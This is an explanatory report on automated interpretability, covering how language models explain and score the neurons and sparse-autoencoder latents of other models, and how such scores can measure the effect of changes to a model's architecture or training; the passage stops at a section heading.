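# Using automated interpretability to measure how interventions change a model's internal structure

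## What is being measured when a model is changed and then explained?

Automated interpretability is a set of methods in which one language model describes the internal parts of another. The describing model receives examples of text that make a part active and writes a short explanation, such as "references to baseball". A language model given only this explanation then predicts when the part will be active, and researchers score the explanation by how closely the predictions match the part's actual activity. OpenAI introduced the procedure in 2023, mainly to annotate an existing model, and tried out a second use in the same work. In this second use, researchers alter how a model is built or trained, explain its parts before and after, and treat the difference as a measurement of what the alteration did.

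### Activations and neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Training sets the model's weights, which stay fixed while the model is in use. The activations are the intermediate values the model computes from a particular text. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) compares the weights to a compiled computer program and the activations to its variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what the variables stand for.

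Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token position separately. The MLP computes many weighted sums and passes each one through an activation function. A neuron is one of these sums together with its activation function. A common activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

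Neurons are natural places to look for meaning because the activation function acts on each one separately. In the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which every layer adds its output, researchers have to look for meaningful directions, which are particular mixtures of the coordinates. The individual coordinates are arbitrary, since one could rotate them, adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate, and have the same model with different numbers in each slot.

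### Why one neuron rarely means one thing

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, so no short description fits them well. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "is in Korean") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction rather than its own neuron. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. Because the directions are not exactly at right angles, when one feature is present, the others appear to be slightly present too. This interference does little harm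 if most features are absent most of the time.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a single number can store two features. Each feature is present with probability *p*, and only the difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$, is stored. A positive *h* indicates the first feature, a negative *h* the second, and zero neither. This reading fails only when both features are present and cancel out, which happens with probability $p^2$, or one input in ten thousand when *p* is 1%. The method depends on treating positive and negative values differently, as ReLU does. The best linear readout recovers only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are.

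Small networks learn such arrangements on their own. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity they kept four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions, and at 90% they kept all five, arranged in a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and the researchers say they are unsure how much carries over to real models.

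Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features at right angles will both show up in every neuron if the pair lies at 45 degrees to the neurons, even though the features don't overlap and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues add that training can favor polysemantic neurons. Suppose four topics are equally common, each predicts a different next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for one topic, the model predicts that topic's word perfectly and guesses among three words for the rest, for an average loss of $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$. If it fires for two topics, the model always guesses between two words and the loss is only $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$, so training favors responding to two topics. A change that removes superposition may therefore still leave neurons that no one can describe.

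### Sparse autoencoders

If the features are directions, one can try to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained on the activations of the model under study, the subject model. It rewrites each activation vector **x** as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **b** is a constant, each $\mathbf{d}_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is a number, zero or greater, that measures how strongly item *i*, called a latent, is active on this input. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) trains the SAE to minimise the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. The error term pushes the SAE to use as many latents as it needs for an accurate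 reconstruction, while the penalty pushes it to use few. Together they push each latent to represent something that recurs.

Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, training dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. One latent fires on Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent and 98% of those that activate it strongly. The neuron with the most similar activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, so someone examining the neurons one by one would have missed Arabic.

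An SAE is trained separately from the subject model and only approximates it, with errors of its own. Neurons are components of the subject model, whereas latents correspond to something in the model only to the extent that the SAE is accurate. Where the difference does not matter, "unit" refers to neurons, latents and other directions.

### Why language models took over the explaining

People used to find out what a unit responds to by reading the passages that activate it most, and they judged changes to a model the same way. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage et al.) replaced the activation function and had people look at neurons without knowing which model they came from. The share of neurons for which they quickly found a clear hypothesis rose from 35% to 60%.

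A person can read a sample of a model's units, but not all of them. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model that is tiny by present standards, has 307,200 MLP neurons. At a minute per neuron, one person would need 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. SAEs add to the work because they are designed to produce more units than the model has neurons. They have also become standard tools. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) describes *GemmaScope 2*, a suite of SAEs and related tools for Google's entire Gemma 3 family, which goes up to 27 billion parameters. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) addresses, as its title states, millions of features.

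Computer vision had an automatic method earlier. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) compared where each unit of an image network was active with where human annotators had marked some 1,200 visual concepts, and labelled the unit with the concept that overlapped best. It used the labels to compare architectures and training methods, so researchers were measuring interventions by explaining units before language models wrote the explanations. Because the method could find only annotated concepts, a unit that tracked some other sensible concept counted as uninterpretable.

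Language models removed the need for the list. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, May 2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL. The model that writes the explanation, now called the explainer, was given text along with the neuron's activations on it. GPT-4 also served as the scorer, using the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on other text. The explanation score measures how closely the predicted activations matched the real ones.

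OpenAI reported over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, about a third of one percent of the total, and acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly. Scores also fell steeply as the subject model grew, according to the lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). In a smaller result that is more relevant to this report, OpenAI found that explanation scores went up when it trained models with different activation functions. The method was therefore used to measure changes to models from the start.

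Later that year, Cunningham and colleagues applied the same scoring method to SAE latents because it could handle thousands of them. The latents scored higher than neurons and several other kinds of direction, although the advantage shrank in later layers and nearly disappeared in the last. The study compared different ways of dividing up the same unchanged model, so the latents' higher scores are not evidence that the model became easier to understand.

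### Two senses of "intervention"

The literature uses "intervention" for two different things. In this report it means a lasting change to the subject model's architecture, training or weights. Examples include a new activation function and fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on new material. Another example comes from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, in which Gao, Rajaram and colleagues forced most of a model's weights to zero during training so that each neuron had only a few connections.

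Many papers also use "intervention" for a temporary change to an internal value while the model runs. This report calls that an activation edit, and it leaves the model unchanged once the run ends. For example, Cunningham and colleagues ran a model on a sentence about Alice and Bob, ran it again with "Vanessa" in Bob's place, and copied the values of chosen latents from the second run into the first to see how far the prediction shifted. They call this intervening. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) has an "intervention mode" that tests whether a neuron causally carries the concept named in its explanation.

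In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only the eight most active neurons in each MLP to pass on a value for any token. They measured the effect of this intervention by explanation score. The model scored 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing. They then gave the finished model a story opening about a hungry boy and forced a neuron that tracks hunger to a strongly negative value. The probability of "eat" dropped sharply, and that of verbs such as "spin" and "wonder" rose. This activation edit tests what one neuron does inside one model, whereas the explanation score compares two models.

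### Three questions that come apart

Someone who explains a model before and after an intervention may want to know whether its units became easier to describe, whether they now represent something different, or whether the model now computes its outputs differently. These are separate questions rather than degrees of one, as a single hypothetical neuron can show.

Suppose a neuron fires on baseball in the original model, and the explainer's description, "baseball", scores 0.8. After fine-tuning on legal documents, the neuron fires on contract law, and the new description, "contract law", also scores 0.8. The score is the same because the neuron is as easy to describe as before, even though what it represents has changed completely. A researcher who looks only at the scores will wrongly conclude that the neuron hasn't changed.

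The model's computation may or may not have changed. Suppose the neuron swapped all its incoming and outgoing weights with a second neuron in the same layer, which now responds to baseball instead of contract law. Every later layer receives the same sums as before, so the model gives the same output on every text. Suppose instead that the first neuron kept its old outgoing weights, which made words like "inning" more likely. Text about contracts now pushes the model towards baseball vocabulary, unless later layers cancel the effect. The first neuron's descriptions and scores, before and after the change, are the same in both cases.

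Fine-tuning is unlikely to produce such a neat swap, but a real experiment also made a layer harder to describe without changing what the network computes. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to a layer of 256 units in an image network, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts that matched some unit, which was the measure of interpretability, fell by 80%. Yet the rest of the network can first undo the rotation, and the outputs are then identical. The size of the drop is specific to one layer of one vision model and a fixed list of concepts, but in other models too, unit labels can change while the computation stays the same.

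An explanation can also stay accurate when a neuron's role changes. OpenAI noted that a neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or might be adding to a count of sentences. An intervention that switched the neuron from one role to the other would leave "fires on full stops" just as accurate, because the explanation covers only what activates the neuron. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken et al.) asks for an account of when a latent is active and a consistent account of what its activity does to later layers. *H-Neurons* (2025), which studies neurons associated with hallucination, separately measures how far instruction tuning rotated a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights. It then averages the two into a single drift score, which does little to distinguish a neuron that responds to something new from one that has a new effect.

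Some studies measure only content. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) passes the activations of successive training checkpoints through one fixed SAE and subtracts each latent's average activation at the start of training from its average at the end. A positive difference means training amplified the latent. This difference does not depend on whether the latent has a clear description, and it cannot by itself show that the model relies on the latent.

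That last gap is the hardest to close with descriptions alone, because a network may not use a feature that someone can describe well. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, from "the information is present in the activations" up to an account that correctly predicts the network's behaviour in situations the account was not fitted to. To show that a network uses a feature, a researcher has to change the feature's value and watch the behaviour, which takes one activation edit in the model before the intervention and another in the model after it.

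## How does an automated pipeline explain a unit and score the explanation?

Researchers who build an automated pipeline have to choose the text the subject model runs on, the passages the explainer sees, how to test the description, and how to average scores over units. Each choice affects the explanation score, so two studies that report explanation scores may have measured different things.

Later studies have borrowed from a pipeline that the research group EleutherAI first described in a July 2024 blog post. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, describes the full version, which they released as the software library delphi. They applied it mainly to SAE latents from two open models, Google's Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

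### Recording activations

Paulo and colleagues ran each subject model on 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public collection of training text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and stored every latent's non-zero activations. The pipeline cannot explain a unit that never fires on the chosen text, so the corpus determines which units a study covers. In a Gemma SAE with 131,000 latents per layer, 30% of the latents fired no more than 200 times, and half of those never fired. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training text, 15% fired fewer than 200 times and only 1% never fired.

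Dictionary size also affects how many latents fire rarely. In an SAE with 16,000 latents for the same model, only about 10% fired fewer than 200 times on RedPajama-v2. The researchers infer that the larger dictionary had learned more latents specific to its training data. Requiring a minimum number of examples also excludes units. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) required ten active passages per latent, which reduced the number of latents it could score in an 8-billion-parameter model by 51%.

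### Choosing examples and writing the explanation

According to Atkinson and Feucht, Bills and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and, for each neuron, showed the explainer the 20 texts that activated it most. The top passages usually share a clear pattern, but they may not represent the unit's weaker activations. The alternative is to sort the active passages by how strongly they activate the unit, divide them into equal groups such as tenths (deciles), and show the explainer some from each group.

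Paulo and colleagues give an example of each method failing. From the top passages for one latent, the explainer wrote that it responds to buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Passages from the whole range also contained "buff" and "Buffy", and the explainer wrote a broader description that included them. In a test on passages of all strengths, a scorer classified 93% correctly with the broad description and 74% with the narrow one. Another latent responds most strongly to food, often leftovers. For this latent, the weaker passages led the explainer to write a vague description about prepositions and possession. The scorer's accuracy was 54% with that description, barely better than guessing, and 89% with the one from the top passages.

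Over more than 500 latents, sampling from the whole range gave a slightly higher median accuracy, 74% against 72%. This advantage depends on the test passages also covering the whole range. If a study used top passages both to write its descriptions and to test them, the scores would not show where the descriptions fail on the rest of the range. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines the methods by showing the explainer up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the non-zero activations.

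The prompt can also vary. Bills and colleagues listed the tokens one per line with their activations beside them. Paulo and colleagues kept each passage whole, put delimiters around the active tokens, and listed the activation strengths underneath. They showed the explainer 40 passages of 32 tokens each and asked for a short description. With passages this short, the explainer is likely to miss a pattern that a latent tracks over several paragraphs.

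Most other changes to the prompt made little difference. Median accuracy rose from 71% with 10 passages to 74% with 40 and did not improve further with 60. Removing the activation strengths lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Asking the explainer to reason step by step took much more computing time and did not raise the scores significantly. In EleutherAI's earlier experiments, step-by-step reasoning led the explainer to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer descriptions.

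### Building the test

The test passages have to be new, because a description could otherwise score well by matching incidental details of the passages used to write it. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses separate articles for explaining and testing, with about 500,000 tokens in each set.

A test also needs passages on which the unit is inactive, to catch descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" matches every active passage, so its recall (the share of active passages it matches) is perfect. But it also matches many inactive passages, so its precision (the share of matching passages that are active) is low. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. It has perfect precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

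The mix of active and inactive test passages varies greatly between studies. Paulo and colleagues test each latent on 100 active passages, ten from each decile, and 100 inactive ones. Van der Ben and colleagues use the ten most active passages and ten random inactive ones.

Random inactive passages make an easy test because few of them contain the word "stop", so the description that is too broad will rarely produce a false alarm. A harder test uses passages that activate a different latent with a similar direction, since these are likely to be about something closely related. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses 50 random passages and up to 50 of these harder ones for each latent.

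### Simulation

In simulation, the score that Bills and colleagues introduced, the scorer reads the description and a passage and predicts how active the unit is on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. The explanation score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations $a_i$ and the predictions $s_i$:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(s_i - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (s_i - \bar s)^2}}$$

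Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the two averages. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is about 0 when the predictions are unrelated to the truth.

Suppose the true activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0, 2 and the scorer predicts 0, 1, 9, 0, 0. Both lists average 2. The true values differ from that average by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and the predictions by −2, −1, 7, −2 and −2. Multiplying these differences token by token and adding the products gives 4 + 2 + 42 + 4 + 0 = 52. The squared differences sum to 48 for the true values and 62 for the predictions, so the score is $52/\sqrt{48 \times 62} \approx 0.95$.

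The scorer missed the activation on the fifth token but lost very little, because the third token contributes 42 of the 52. If it had predicted 9 for the second token and 1 for the third, the score would have been −0.22. Correlation also ignores scale. Predictions of 0, 0, 4, 0, 1 would score a perfect 1 even though they are half the true values. This is useful because the scorer has no information about how large the unit's activations get.

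Real scores are much lower than in this example. Atkinson and Feucht report an average of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports an average over 49 latents of 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is close to the theoretical chance level of 0.

Most units are inactive on nearly all text, so a random sample may contain no activations to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top-activating and random passages, and this "top-and-random" sample became standard. It reduces the compute needed for scoring, but strong activations are far more common in it than in ordinary text. EleutherAI adds that simulation favours broad descriptions. A scorer that predicts a high activation on every "stop" can still get a high correlation.

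Researchers can also compute scores with the same name in different ways. Van der Ben and colleagues define simulation as a prediction for each token, but in the prompt they print, they ask the scorer for one number per text.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that the main thing to predict about an SAE latent is whether it is active. A latent is zero almost everywhere, so correctly predicting when it is active, and assuming its usual strength when it is, would capture most of the variation in its activations. They therefore treat a description as a classifier that separates passages where the latent is active from passages where it is not.

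In detection, the scorer reads the description and a handful of passages, five at a time in delphi, and answers 1 or 0 for each, depending on whether the passage fits. One way to score the answers is balanced accuracy:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{active passages accepted}}{\text{all active passages}} + \frac{\text{inactive passages rejected}}{\text{all inactive passages}}\right)$$

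Chance level for balanced accuracy is 0.5. Ordinary accuracy would mislead when the numbers of active and inactive passages differ. EleutherAI tested each latent on 50 active and 20 inactive passages, so a scorer that always answered 1 (active) would have been right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been 0.5.

The other common measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which requires a graded answer, such as the probability the scorer assigns to "1". It equals the probability that a randomly chosen active passage gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one, with ties counting as half:

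$$\text{AUROC} = P(v_{\text{active}} > v_{\text{inactive}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(v_{\text{active}} = v_{\text{inactive}})$$

Chance level is again 0.5. If the scorer only answers 0 or 1, the AUROC equals the balanced accuracy, so it adds information only when the scorer gives graded answers.

Fuzzing applies the same idea to tokens. The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether every marked token fits the description. In correct items, the marked tokens are the ones that activated the latent. For incorrect items, EleutherAI marked randomly chosen inactive tokens, as many as were marked in the correct items on average. Researchers score the answers by balanced accuracy or AUROC, as in detection. When Paulo and colleagues paired latents with random descriptions, the median score was 0.51 on both detection and fuzzing.

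Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that fires on words such as "is" in certain formal sentences. Its description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing because the scorer could easily tell whether the marks were on such verbs. It scored 0.43 on detection, below chance, because the description gives too little information about which sentences activate the latent. Another latent fires on parts of web addresses. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the scorer has to work out for itself which part of the address is active.

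Across 800 descriptions, fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with simulation scores, compared with 0.44 for detection. People also rated how well 81 descriptions fitted the text. Fuzzing agreed with these ratings best, at 0.69, followed by simulation at 0.60 and detection at 0.59. However, a high fuzzing score may not come from the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that, on some stored test items, a rule that checked only the position of the marks scored higher than the language models did.

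Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that do not require the scorer to answer a question. In surprisal scoring, a language model computes how probable each passage **x** is after the description *z* and after a neutral phrase $z_0$, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference,

$$\log p(\mathbf{x} \mid z) - \log p(\mathbf{x} \mid z_0),$$

should be larger for active passages, and the score is the AUROC of this difference. Embedding scoring uses a small model that turns texts into vectors. It measures how similar each passage's vector is to the description's, and again computes the AUROC. Both are at chance at 0.5, and both agreed with the human ratings much less well, at 0.34 for surprisal and 0.32 for embedding.

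### What a balanced test hides

In a typical detection test, half of the passages activate the unit, while in ordinary text almost none do. Suppose a unit fires on 1 in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, and the scorer labels 80% of the active passages and 10% of the inactive ones as active. Its balanced accuracy is (0.8 + 0.9)/2 = 0.85, which looks good. In a test with 100 passages of each kind, it labels 80 active and 10 inactive passages as active, for a precision of 89%.

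If the same scorer is applied to 100,000 ordinary passages, of which only 100 activate the unit, it accepts 80 of the active passages. It also accepts 10% of the 99,900 inactive passages, which is 9,990. Only 80 of the 10,070 passages it accepts activate the unit, so precision is 0.8%, and someone using the description to find activating text would be wrong more than 99% of the time. AUROC does not reveal this problem either, because it also does not depend on how common active passages are.

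Adding more random inactive passages to the test is a slow way to detect a description that is too broad. Suppose a unit is active on about 0.1% of passages, and its description matches all of those plus an equal number of inactive ones. The description's precision is 50%, but its false alarm rate is about 0.1%, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. A test with 100 random inactive passages would usually contain no false alarms, and the description would appear perfect.

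Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this worry into a test of the scores themselves. They took a description that fits a unit and made it too narrow, by deleting half of the labels that mark where the concept occurs, or too broad, by adding wrong labels. A sound score should drop in both cases. Of 18 scores, only five passed:

- Pearson correlation
- cosine similarity
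- area under the precision–recall curve
- F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- intersection over union, which is the number of inputs that are both active and matching divided by the number that are either

AUROC failed, and so did recall on its own. Correlation also failed when the researchers computed it on a top-and-random sample, as studies usually do for simulation scores.

In their example, a neuron responds to pets in a set of six pictures, two of dogs and one each of a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The description "animal" has perfect recall, and "dog" has perfect precision. Intersection over union is 0.5 for "animal" and 0.67 for "dog", and reaches 1 only for "pet".

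### Scores that start from the description

Detection starts from passages that are known to be active or inactive. Purity, which van der Ben and colleagues take from an evaluation framework called FADE, starts from the concept. The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the description, as 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers discard the unclear cases rated 1. They then rank the remaining passages by how strongly they activate the unit and compute the average precision:

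$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{k \,:\, \text{passage } k \text{ fits}} \frac{\text{fitting passages among the top } k}{k}$$

*P* is the number of passages that fit the description. If the first, second and fourth of five ranked passages fit, the terms are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the score is 0.92. If the two passages that don't fit come first, the terms are 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and the score is 0.48. Purity is therefore low when passages that don't fit the description activate the unit strongly, as happens with polysemantic units.

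The chance level of purity depends on the share of passages that fit the explanation. On a large set, a random ranking gives an average precision close to that share, so a score of 0.6 is far above chance if 5% of the passages fit but about chance level if 60% do. A purity score is hard to interpret unless the study reports the share.

In generation scoring, a language model writes new passages that fit the description, instead of drawing them from the corpus, and the score is the share that activate the unit. EleutherAI had a model write ten passages for each of 300 descriptions and found that a significant fraction of the descriptions did not lead to text that activated the latent they described. Either the descriptions lacked necessary context or the model wrote poor examples.

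*SAEExplainer* (2026), which trains an explainer on feedback from activations, discusses a latent whose public description was "web development instructions". Texts that a model wrote from that description did not activate the latent. The trained explainer identified the subject as the Dart programming language, and texts about Dart activated the latent strongly. Generation scoring doesn't penalise descriptions that are too narrow, however. Passages written from the description "'stop' after 'don't'" would all activate EleutherAI's latent, so the description would get a perfect score even though it omits "won't".

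### From single units to one number

Studies usually report the mean or median score over a sample of units because scoring all of them costs too much. Scores vary widely within a sample. For the 131,000-latent Gemma SAE, Paulo and colleagues report a median detection score of 0.74, with the middle half of the latents scoring between 0.63 and 0.85.

How researchers draw the sample also matters, because an intervention could change the average over important units without changing the average over typical ones, or vice versa. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* keeps two samples separate for each SAE: the 100 latents whose removal damages the model most and 100 random active latents.

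Some studies build a penalty into each unit's score before averaging. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) tests each latent on four active and four inactive passages. If $r^+$ is the share of active passages that the judge accepts and $r^-$ the share of inactive ones it rejects, the latent's score is their harmonic mean:

$$I = \frac{2\,r^+ r^-}{r^+ + r^-}$$

The SAE's score is the average over 1,000 latents, multiplied by 100. A judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 but gets a score of 0. A judge that flips a coin would average about 43, so the chance level depends on how the judge guesses.

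Repeating the procedure gives some idea of the noise in the scores. *DECODE* (2026) uses three independent explanations for each latent and three scores for each explanation. Most studies use a single explanation, even though van der Ben and colleagues found that the choice of corpus, examples and explainer can affect scores more than the type of SAE does.

### Scoring what a unit does to the output

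All these scores compare a description with the unit's activations. Bills and colleagues also devised one that takes the rest of the model into account. They replaced a neuron's activations with the scorer's predictions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. In the notation of Atkinson and Feucht, slightly simplified, the ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{predicted}}(x),\, m(x))\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}(m_{\text{mean}}(x),\, m(x))\big]}$$

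where $m(x)$ is the normal output on text *x*, the other two outputs come from setting the neuron to its predicted or its average activation, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The score is 1 if the predictions leave the output unchanged and 0 if they do no better than the average. Because this score was expensive to compute, Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

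Some units are better described by the tokens they make more likely than by the text that activates them. In a small model called Pythia, EleutherAI examined a latent that fired on function words and punctuation with nothing obvious in common. The explainer could not find a pattern until it was also shown the tokens the latent made more likely, such as "she", "her" and "herself". It then produced a simple description, that the latent promotes female pronouns. Detection is a poor way to test this description because the scorer would have to guess from each passage whether the subject model was about to produce a pronoun.

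Paulo and colleagues score such descriptions by how each latent affects the subject model's output. They call the method intervention scoring, although it applies an activation edit. For each latent, they take 40 passages and cut each one off at the first token that activates the latent. The explainer receives ten of these, along with the next tokens that become most probable when the latent is amplified, and writes a short description such as "numbers". The subject model then continues each of the other 30 passages by up to eight tokens, once normally and once with the latent amplified.

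The scorer reads a continuation, followed by a statement that the passage contains an amplified amount of something, and assigns a probability to the description in that place. The score is the average difference in log probability:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{edited text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{clean text})\big]$$

If the scorer gives "numbers" a probability of 2% after the edited text and 0.5% after the clean text, that pair contributes $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. A description unrelated to the effect of the edit should score about 0. Subtracting the log-probability after the clean text cancels the advantage of common phrases, which are probable after any text.

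A strong enough edit would make almost any latent look interpretable, because the model would repeat the same few words regardless of the prompt. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare edits of equal strength, which they define as the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and edited next-token distributions:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, p_{\text{edited}}) = \sum_t p_{\text{clean}}(t)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{clean}}(t)}{p_{\text{edited}}(t)}$$

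If the clean model gives two possible next tokens 50% each and the edited model gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. For each latent, the researchers adjust the amplification until the average divergence is within 10% of a chosen value.

Intervention scores and fuzzing scores were slightly negatively correlated, so some latents that look uninterpretable from their activations have effects that are easy to describe. For example, one latent makes the model produce words about reputation but has a detection score of only 0.6. Intervention scores were low in early layers and higher in late ones, probably because late layers are closer to the output, so an average over all layers would be a poor guide to any one of them. The method also measures only a latent's immediate effect, because eight tokens are too few to show a change in the course of a whole paragraph.

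### An agent that scores both ends

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of description in *From Input to Output*. They built DAFI, a language model agent that describes what activates each latent, what the latent promotes, and how the two are related. In their example, a latent that responds to words about cats promotes "cute" and "lovely". The third description would be that text about cats leads the model towards affectionate language.

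Each description has its own score. For the input, a language model writes prompts that should activate the latent and closely related ones that should not. Act is the share of the former that activate it, Bnd is the share of the latter that leave it inactive, and the input score is their harmonic mean. For the output, the agent amplifies the latent and records which tokens' logits, the raw values behind the next-token probabilities, rise or fall. A judge model picks out the tokens that match the description. The score is

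$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{total rise of matching tokens} - \text{total fall of matching tokens}}{\text{total rise of all tokens}}$$

Suppose "cute" rises by 3, "lovely" by 2 and an unrelated token by 1, while "fierce" falls by 2. The description "affectionate words" scores 5/6, or 0.83. The description "adjectives" also matches "fierce", so it scores (5 − 2)/6, or 0.5. A judge model then rates the stated relation between input and output from 1 to 5, based on the descriptions and the evidence for them.

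A latent passes if Act and Bnd are both at least 0.8, the output score is at least 0.5 and the rating is at least 4. If it fails, the agent works out which part went wrong, gathers more evidence and tries again, for up to ten rounds. The agent can start from corpus examples or, without a corpus, place every vocabulary token in a short template such as "The …" and record which ones activate the latent. For a single latent, the template method uses 87% fewer token positions than a corpus pass, but its final input score was slightly lower, at 88.5% against 91.4%.

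On 100 latents from a small Gemma model, DAFI had an input score of 91.4%, against 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that explains only the input side. DAFI's output score was 66.7%, against 27.8% for the Token Change method. The output comparison is biased towards DAFI because DAFI revises its descriptions using the same score that the study reports and keeps the best round. The ratings of the relation have some independent support. Two researchers rated 40 latents without seeing the agent's scores, and their ratings had rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.78 with the judge's.

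A description of what activates a latent is often a poor guide to what the latent does. Of 250 latents, 215 had input and output descriptions that both passed, and 70.7% of those 215 responded to one thing and promoted another. Most of the differences made sense, as with a latent that responds to tourism and promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia". In about 7% of the 215, the researchers found no connection, as with a latent that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". The exact shares depend on how the researchers, with help from a language model, decided what counts as the same concept.

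### Costs and the choice of models

Writing a description is cheap compared with testing it. Paulo and colleagues estimated that explaining a million latents would cost about $200. Their estimates for scoring 100,000 latents, with 100 test passages each, are much higher:

| Score | Input tokens per latent | Cost with Llama 70B | Cost with Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
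| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the scorer's probabilities for the prompt tokens, which the providers of leading closed models did not supply. Embedding scoring would cost about $50. DAFI, at the other extreme, uses 758,000 tokens per latent, more than forty times as many as detection. It suits a few latents of special interest, while the cheaper scores can cover a whole dictionary.

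The choice of explainer mattered little once the model was large enough. With Llama 70B as the scorer, descriptions by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 70B and a person had median detection scores of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.74, while those by Llama 8B scored 0.70. The human descriptions did score higher than the models' on simulation, at 0.36 against about 0.30, but they covered only 100 latents.

The scorer deserves as much attention, because a weaker scorer gives the same descriptions lower scores. Replacing Llama 70B with Llama 8B as the scorer reduced the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70. Replacing the 131,000-latent Gemma SAE with the 16,000-latent one lowered the median by the same amount. A researcher who changed scorers between two measurements could mistake the resulting difference in scores for a change in the units.

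Another risk of using the same model as explainer and scorer is that it may favour its own wording. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral models write descriptions and test each other's. Liu and colleagues had a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the judgements that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had made for DAFI. The two models gave the same pass-or-fail judgement in 87% of cases for the output and 80% for the relation between input and output.

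## What would show that a model has become more interpretable?

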